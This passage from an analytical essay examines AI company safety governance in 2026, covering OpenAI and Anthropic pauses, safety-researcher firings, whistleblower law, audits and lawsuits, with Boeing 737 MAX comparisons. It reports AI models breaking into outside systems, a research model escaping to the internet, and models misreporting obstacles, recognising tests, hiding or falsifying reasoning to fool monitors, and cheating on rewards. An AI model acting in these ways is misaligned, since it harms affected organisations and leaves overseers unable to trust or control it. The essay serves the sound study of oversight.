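Anthropic's argument fits the race model, in which only a team with a comfortable lead can take full precautions without falling behind. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than leaving it in place while expecting to break it. But a promise to act against one's own interest is useful only if it still binds when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic already had rivals when it made this one in 2023. Its leaders wrote the rule and could change it, so the rule could restrain an employee but not the company.

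The replacement also leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has a significant lead. In November OpenAI said its newest model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). When companies overtake each other within weeks, each can sincerely deny having a significant lead, so a condition that requires one may never be met.

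### What the companies stopped in 2026

Judging only by the rewrite, one would expect neither company to stop anything costly. In fact both did so within the year.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | How long | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI, which named no individual | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | After |
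| Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Tests suggesting that it had reached the Critical threshold | OpenAI, under its safety framework | From 7 August to early September | Before any known harm by Astra |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | OpenAI, which named no individual | 11 days | After an escape that OpenAI says it contained |
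| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether it kept to its instructions | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Permanently; a successor followed on 17 November | Before release |
| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | The discovery that its models had broken into real systems | Anthropic | Several weeks | After |
| The start of training for a new Anthropic model | A wish for better security | Anthropic | Six weeks | Before any known harm by that model |

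Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then examined each job separately to decide whether it could resume. It says these restrictions caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also compromised four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

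The Astra delay is better evidence of foresight, because Astra took no part in the attack and OpenAI had written the rule behind the delay before knowing which model would trigger it. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

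Rivalry affected how the companies talked about pausing. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had responded to OpenAI's pause by saying its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. By then Anthropic had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations, and on 31 August it described pauses of its own. If a rival can present a company's pause as proof that its models are worse, the company has one more reason not to announce the pause, or not to pause at all.

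### The decision to start again

A pause prevents harm while it lasts. After that, safety depends on what the company required before resuming. Schedule pressure returns when those requirements are set, because everyone can see what the company would lose by waiting another week.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026), once its new security requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. By then it had reduced the number of services through which a model might get online, keeping some for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.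 Many of these weaknesses had probably been there when the company resumed training in August.

OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October. It said it had fixed the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also cut off internet access during frontier training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that the agents had found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim does not rule out routes that take some effort.

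The agents' exercise was a much better basis for a restart than a list of completed repairs, because the agents looked for what the engineers had missed. But OpenAI set the exercise, judged the results and decided when they were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside could have objected in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

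### Why OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg notes that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The day after the release, OpenAI pointed to its new safety cases and stage-by-stage reviews, and said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also claimed that GPT-6.2 had the company's strongest safeguards so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's safety report. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

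Some results were worse than GPT-6 Astra's. The new model more often failed to mention known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault similar to one that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to talk into breaking its rules, and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

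OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all this. Its grounds for release were that the model behaved roughly as well as the last one and had more protection around it, not that OpenAI had eliminated the faults. Mowshowitz objects that a similar score means safety has worsened if the model is more capable and better at recognising tests. He accepts that monitors that see the model's reasoning and actions can still catch individual attempts at sabotage or escape.

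If OpenAI judges each model mainly against the last one it released, it could accept a series of small declines that it would have rejected as a single drop, much as NASA's engineers came to accept burnt O-rings. A fixed minimum, written down before testing begins, would guard against this.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. GPT-6.1 was an update, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it prepared a better update. Customers would also have noticed its known faults, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too, as Zuckerberg's argument about trust implies. It would have been much harder to cancel a flagship model over a danger that customers could not see.

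### A job that survives the objection

Concerns from OpenAI's researchers helped stop the release of GPT-6.1, so staff can influence a release. It is less clear whether they feel safe doing so. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October for what it called a significant breach of trust.

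*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. The company says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". All three deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

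The three had been raising concerns about new designs that could make models more capable but their reasoning harder to read. Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies should agree not to build such models, and had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. OpenAI had also assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR had hired Greenblatt. Korbak's job therefore included some contact with Greenblatt, although OpenAI had not approved Signal for it.

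Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. The company alleges a "pattern of misconduct" but has given no public details, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* points out. Every company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, including safety researchers. A similar dispute followed when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

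Whoever is right, employees who cannot find out what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to say nothing to auditors. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the clear rules he requests on how staff may deal with auditors would also suit a company that wants to protect its secrets.

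As far as has been reported, none of the three lost a job for trying to stop a particular launch. Their case is about an earlier step, when someone decides whether an objection is worth making.

### Models that may never be released

Seven weeks later, a larger group of more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told a reporter that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers would find a way to control such models, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

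Their technical worry is that as models become more capable, they get better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. If that is right, staff are losing the information they would need to justify stopping a launch or a training run.

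Several employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still to come and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security, which is probably the six-week delay in the table. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the story includes no reply from executives to the specific charge about profits.

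Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these fears are, because worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones, and Mills doesn't say how many employees disagree. But Anthropic's alignment lead publicly expressed a similar concern in September, writing that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Staff and leaders seem to disagree more about whether the leaders will act on the risk than about the risk itself.

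Anthropic's spokesperson also made the best objection to assuming that cancelling a launch removes the danger: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been released. A company that withholds a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it can still use the model for its own research, overseen only by its own staff. Some insiders would like companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell access to what the models produce. A company that did this would never decide whether to launch those models, so a right to block launches would be useless. People inside the company would need the right to stop training and internal use, and outsiders are much less likely to notice when someone exercises that right.

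### Executives who agree and executives who are overruled

The stops of 2026 show that AI companies can hold back despite competition. OpenAI lost two weeks of important training in the summer and 11 days in the autumn while Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and neither company collapsed. The autumn pause took up about a seventh of the 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a significant delay in a close race.

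These stops are much weaker evidence that people lower down can stop work. Neither company has described any of them as a case in which someone overruled its executives, and no one needs a veto when the chief executive agrees that work should stop. The competition view's main prediction is about cases where the chief executive disagrees. The closest public example is the exchange of emails before the July attack, in which executives answered a concern about monitoring by citing the release date.

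The timing of the pauses partly supports the competition view. The longest interruptions to OpenAI's training followed an attack on another company, when continuing as before would also have had serious drawbacks. Astra's delay and Anthropic's six weeks came before any known harm by the models concerned, so such harm is not the only reason executives pause. In Astra's case, a written threshold seems to have helped because it created a duty to act on a test result. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to create a similar duty, but the company's leaders later decided it was too burdensome to keep.

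Outsiders would probably never hear of an engineer who stopped an experiment over her manager's objections, or of one who tried and failed. OpenAI's proposed safety cases would create better evidence, because any one of several senior managers could veto a training run. The informative case will be the first time one of them vetoes a run that the chief executive wants. It will matter whether the run stays stopped and whether the manager still has the job a year later.

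## Can outsiders see and correct a company's safety practice?

A manager who vetoes a training run is more likely to prevail if someone outside the company can check the evidence and enforce the decision. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had this role for decades. It can ground unsafe aircraft, but in March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

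### A regulator that relied on Boeing's staff

Both crashes involved new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

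The first aircraft to crash, operated by Lion Air of Indonesia, had the same problem on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The crew landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew did not know what had saved the aircraft.

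The FAA could have demanded a safer design, but it depended heavily on Boeing to explain how the design worked. It lets manufacturers' employees do some of its checks, such as approving designs and witnessing tests. Boeing pays its employees who do this work, even though they represent the FAA while doing it. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of these employees said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers on the 737 MAX programme also kept a countdown clock in a conference room, similar to NASA's countdown screensaver.

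The committee's staff blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They accused the agency of regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts an industry's interests ahead of the public's. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS in about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not give the FAA the test result.

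Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules, but the staff took that compliance as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two planes of a model that met them had crashed within five months. In Leveson's terms, the FAA had enough authority but poor feedback, because much of its information came from people whose careers depended on Boeing.

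In 2020 Congress ordered a panel of experts to examine Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of the company's documents and held over 250 interviews. Its report appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. By then more than 1,000 people at Boeing did work on the FAA's behalf. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Employees, including some who did the FAA's work, doubted that they could report a problem openly and without retaliation.

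Boeing had reorganised the FAA's work to protect those employees from interference, and the panel thought this had helped. But managers could still punish them through their pay or by choosing them for unpaid leave. A manager who set someone's salary might also investigate that person's safety report.

Boeing had many safety documents, but the panel believed that the company had written them mainly to satisfy regulators and that they did not help the average employee understand their part in safety. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but did not measure what they had learned. Product safety determined about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

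In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a piece of fuselage filling an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The panel had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, but it wrote that quality problems of this kind had made it more concerned. It reviewed no other manufacturer, so its findings do not show whether Boeing was worse than its competitors. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and says it is tracking each one (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

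Frontier developers have more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's delegated staff had to follow FAA-approved procedures, whereas an AI company chooses most of its own tests, judges the results and decides how much to publish.

### Grades for published promises

Outsiders can at least read a company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

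A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science. This is clearest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median company scored 20 percent for governance, but one that copied its competitors' best practices would score 75 percent.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on risk culture. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive whose job was to manage risk. Many frameworks used the phrase "may consider" for important steps such as a pause, without making clear who would decide or who could veto the decision.

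These scores grade published documents and are weak evidence of conduct. A company gets no credit for good habits it hasn't published, but it can get credit for copying a competitor's wording before it has changed anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A score of 10 percent for risk culture therefore does not mean that staff hide bad news, which someone could learn only by talking to them. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework of the 12, but in 2026 it overlooked break-ins by its own models for months.

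The criteria come from a proposed standard that one of the raters helped write, so a low score partly measures disagreement with that standard. However, the raters published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

Because of the ratings, boards, investors and regulators now have a list of the promises that a company has not made. But the company still writes the document, so it controls the evidence. The ratings would prove useful if, for instance, a company raised its score by appointing an internal auditor, who then told the board something the executives would rather have kept quiet.

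### Who may speak, and to whom

Employees know much more about a company's conduct than its documents show. But until May 2024, former OpenAI staff who criticised the company risked losing their shares under an exit agreement that they were not allowed to mention. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. While the terms were secret, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they feared losing their shares.

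The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for people who went public after those channels failed.

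California and the European Union now require part of this. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. The EU's existing whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors |
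| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom they may tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or over the problem | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| What the recipient must do | Large developers must run an anonymous channel and give the employee monthly updates | Acknowledge the report within seven days, and normally give feedback within three months |

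Both laws let a worried employee report to a legal authority outside the company. But California's threshold is high. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face might have struggled to show that they expected harm on that scale. An engineer with no formal responsibility for risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. EU law covers more people, but it may do little for a researcher fired in San Francisco.

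OpenAI announced its own reporting channel on 16 September 2026. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can now flag a case in which a model may have misbehaved. The safety and alignment teams review the case and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. If the reviewers decide against disclosure, the employee can appeal to senior leaders.

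These deadlines are far shorter than the earlier delays. OpenAI announced the channel with six incidents, the oldest from October 2025, so the public had waited up to 11 months to learn of them. But the third track, for larger investigations, will take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no fixed limit for it. It will generally cover complex cases that involve other organisations, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the people affected by those cases need information most urgently. OpenAI can also delay details for legal or security reasons, and an employee's final appeal is to leaders whom the disclosure may embarrass.

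Fifteen days after the announcement, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

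Some evidence supports the claim that OpenAI tolerated criticism. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* notes that all three had regularly posted about AI safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote three weeks before he was fired that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

The dispute between OpenAI and three safety researchers it fired is about what the researchers told outside experts. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and his colleague Mikita Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

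SB 53 might not have protected them even if they were right, because it covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither.

To judge whether these protections work, a regulator could collect figures on how many employees appealed a decision, how many won, and how many of them still worked there two years later, without learning any trade secrets. These figures would be more useful than the number of reports a company receives, because a higher count can be a sign of openness, as Edmondson found in hospitals.

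### Inspectors with access to the records

Inspectors can ask about a problem without waiting for an employee to take the risk of blowing the whistle. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts regularly examine frontier developers, with secure access to confidential information. Auditors would study the whole organisation, including its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions.

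Auditors could interview staff and read records of decisions. They could also see how a company divides its computing power, which would have let them check whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the fifth it had promised.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody can yet do this. They recommend that the leading developers aim next for the second level, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them less dependent on the company's statements.

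Audit conclusions would also expire under the proposal, because a model or its safeguards can change within days. The proposal combines occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. A serious incident or a new release would trigger another review.

An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and make people wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. They also propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that already evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain business from the plan. That conflict of interest does not make the plan wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else set the standards.

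Companies have begun to give evaluators inside access. In September OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. It was still finalising its contracts on 9 October, but by 19 November it had what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

An evaluator who works inside the company could learn of a problem in time to prevent an accident, which nobody outside OpenAI could do between May and July. But the company decides whom to invite, what they can see and whether to renew the arrangement. Staff can also withhold information, and if they fear being fired for speaking frankly, even an evaluator inside the company may learn little.

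Evaluators may also have reasons to withhold criticism. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that safety researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic because much of their field's funding comes from people connected with the company. The Center is hardly neutral, since it led a public statement against Anthropic in November. Still, the plan by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 percent of their shares could make the problem worse. Evaluators sometimes disagree with the company in public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

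A company can end voluntary access at any time. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, but the federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. These measures would give boards another source of information, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the accord.

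The best evidence that inspection works is inspectors finding a serious fault that the company had missed, as METR and Redwood did in OpenAI's monitoring. A further test is whether inspectors can go back and confirm the repair.

### Lawsuits and stop orders

Auditors can report a danger but usually cannot make anyone act on it, while a court can. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing more advanced models. The groups argue that the companies' business practices are unfair under California law and create a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the public.

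Much of the evidence outsiders use comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites incidents in which models gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If insurers couldn't cover one, the threat of damages would be a weak deterrent against the worst accidents, because nobody could pay.

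The groups face legal obstacles. Under the law they rely on, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult for campaigners who are mainly worried about future harm. The judge would also have to decide how dangerous a technology must be before a court can stop its development, a question that Congress has not answered.

Governments do not need to show such a loss, and some have made similar requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June and later asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They are seeking penalties, as well as a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

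A lawsuit can be useful even if it never produces a ban, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors and used internal records to argue that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement and changes to the board's oversight. But the directors' insurers paid, so the directors themselves lost little money.

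In a lawsuit, companies can dispute which documents are relevant, and a settlement may keep the documents secret. The AI lawsuits will improve oversight if they lead to court orders that give outsiders continuing access to safety records and someone independent confirms that the companies obey.

Congress could instead create a specific power to stop a dangerous model. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to people in Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the commerce secretary would have to approve each request personally and convince a federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would be enough. The order would expire after 45 days,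 and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it, so it would need to win nine times to stop a training run for a year.

The draft would also prevent states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would undo most of the AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin suspects that Anthropic also meant to take away states' power to halt a dangerous model, although the leaked text does not do this.

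He concedes that Anthropic has a reason to want strict limits on federal power. Some officials in the Trump administration are hostile to the company and might use broad power to extract political favours while ignoring real dangers. He proposes letting state attorneys general bring a case too, so that one official's refusal could not block every request. This seems a clear improvement, because the court would still have to examine the evidence.

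It would not make the process fast, though. OpenAI's agents reached the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face, and a government lawyer would have had trouble preparing a detailed case in that time. A court order is better suited to a danger that builds over weeks. The government would also depend on the company for much of its evidence, so a power to stop models would be of little use without inspectors, incident reports or whistleblowers.

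Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and the company says it will rewrite the part about state laws. According to Wiblin, the changes announced so far would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but would not let them stop training or deployment.

### Paperwork and concealment

Outside checks can also make a company worse at managing risk. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations under constant audit learn to produce records that auditors can check, which is not the same as doing the work better. Boeing's count of completed training courses is an example. Documenting safeguards also takes time that engineers could spend testing them.

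Enforcement can lead companies to make vaguer safety promises. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone gives it little reason to keep an expensive promise. But the fine does give a company's lawyers a reason to remove any promise specific enough to be clearly broken. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

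Candour can also create legal risk. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit quote executives who spoke frankly about the risks, and lawyers who read the complaint will probably advise executives to say less. Companies have already disclosed some incidents late, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them another reason to wait or to avoid searching old records.

Aviation deals with this partly by separating reports from punishment. Boeing, a union and the FAA run a confidential reporting scheme in Washington state. The 2024 panel wanted one at every Boeing site because other companies had gained useful safety information from schemes that do not punish people who report. An AI regulator could similarly reduce penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and raise them for incidents it hides. A careless company might escape punishment by confessing quickly, so it should still owe full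 compensation to the people it has harmed.

Studies in other industries suggest that inspections can make workplaces safer. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with similar workplaces it had not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The study measured everyday injuries, so it is weak evidence about whether inspections prevent rare disasters.

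Who pays the inspector also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. The ordinary auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The auditors under the new rules were far more truthful, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

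AI companies still choose their own embedded evaluators. A regulator could copy the Gujarat rules by collecting a fee from every frontier developer, assigning the evaluators itself and sending a second team to repeat part of their work. A judgement about safety culture is harder to check than a pollution reading from a chimney, but the second team could at least take ten alerts that the first team said the company had handled properly and ask the staff who were on duty what they did.
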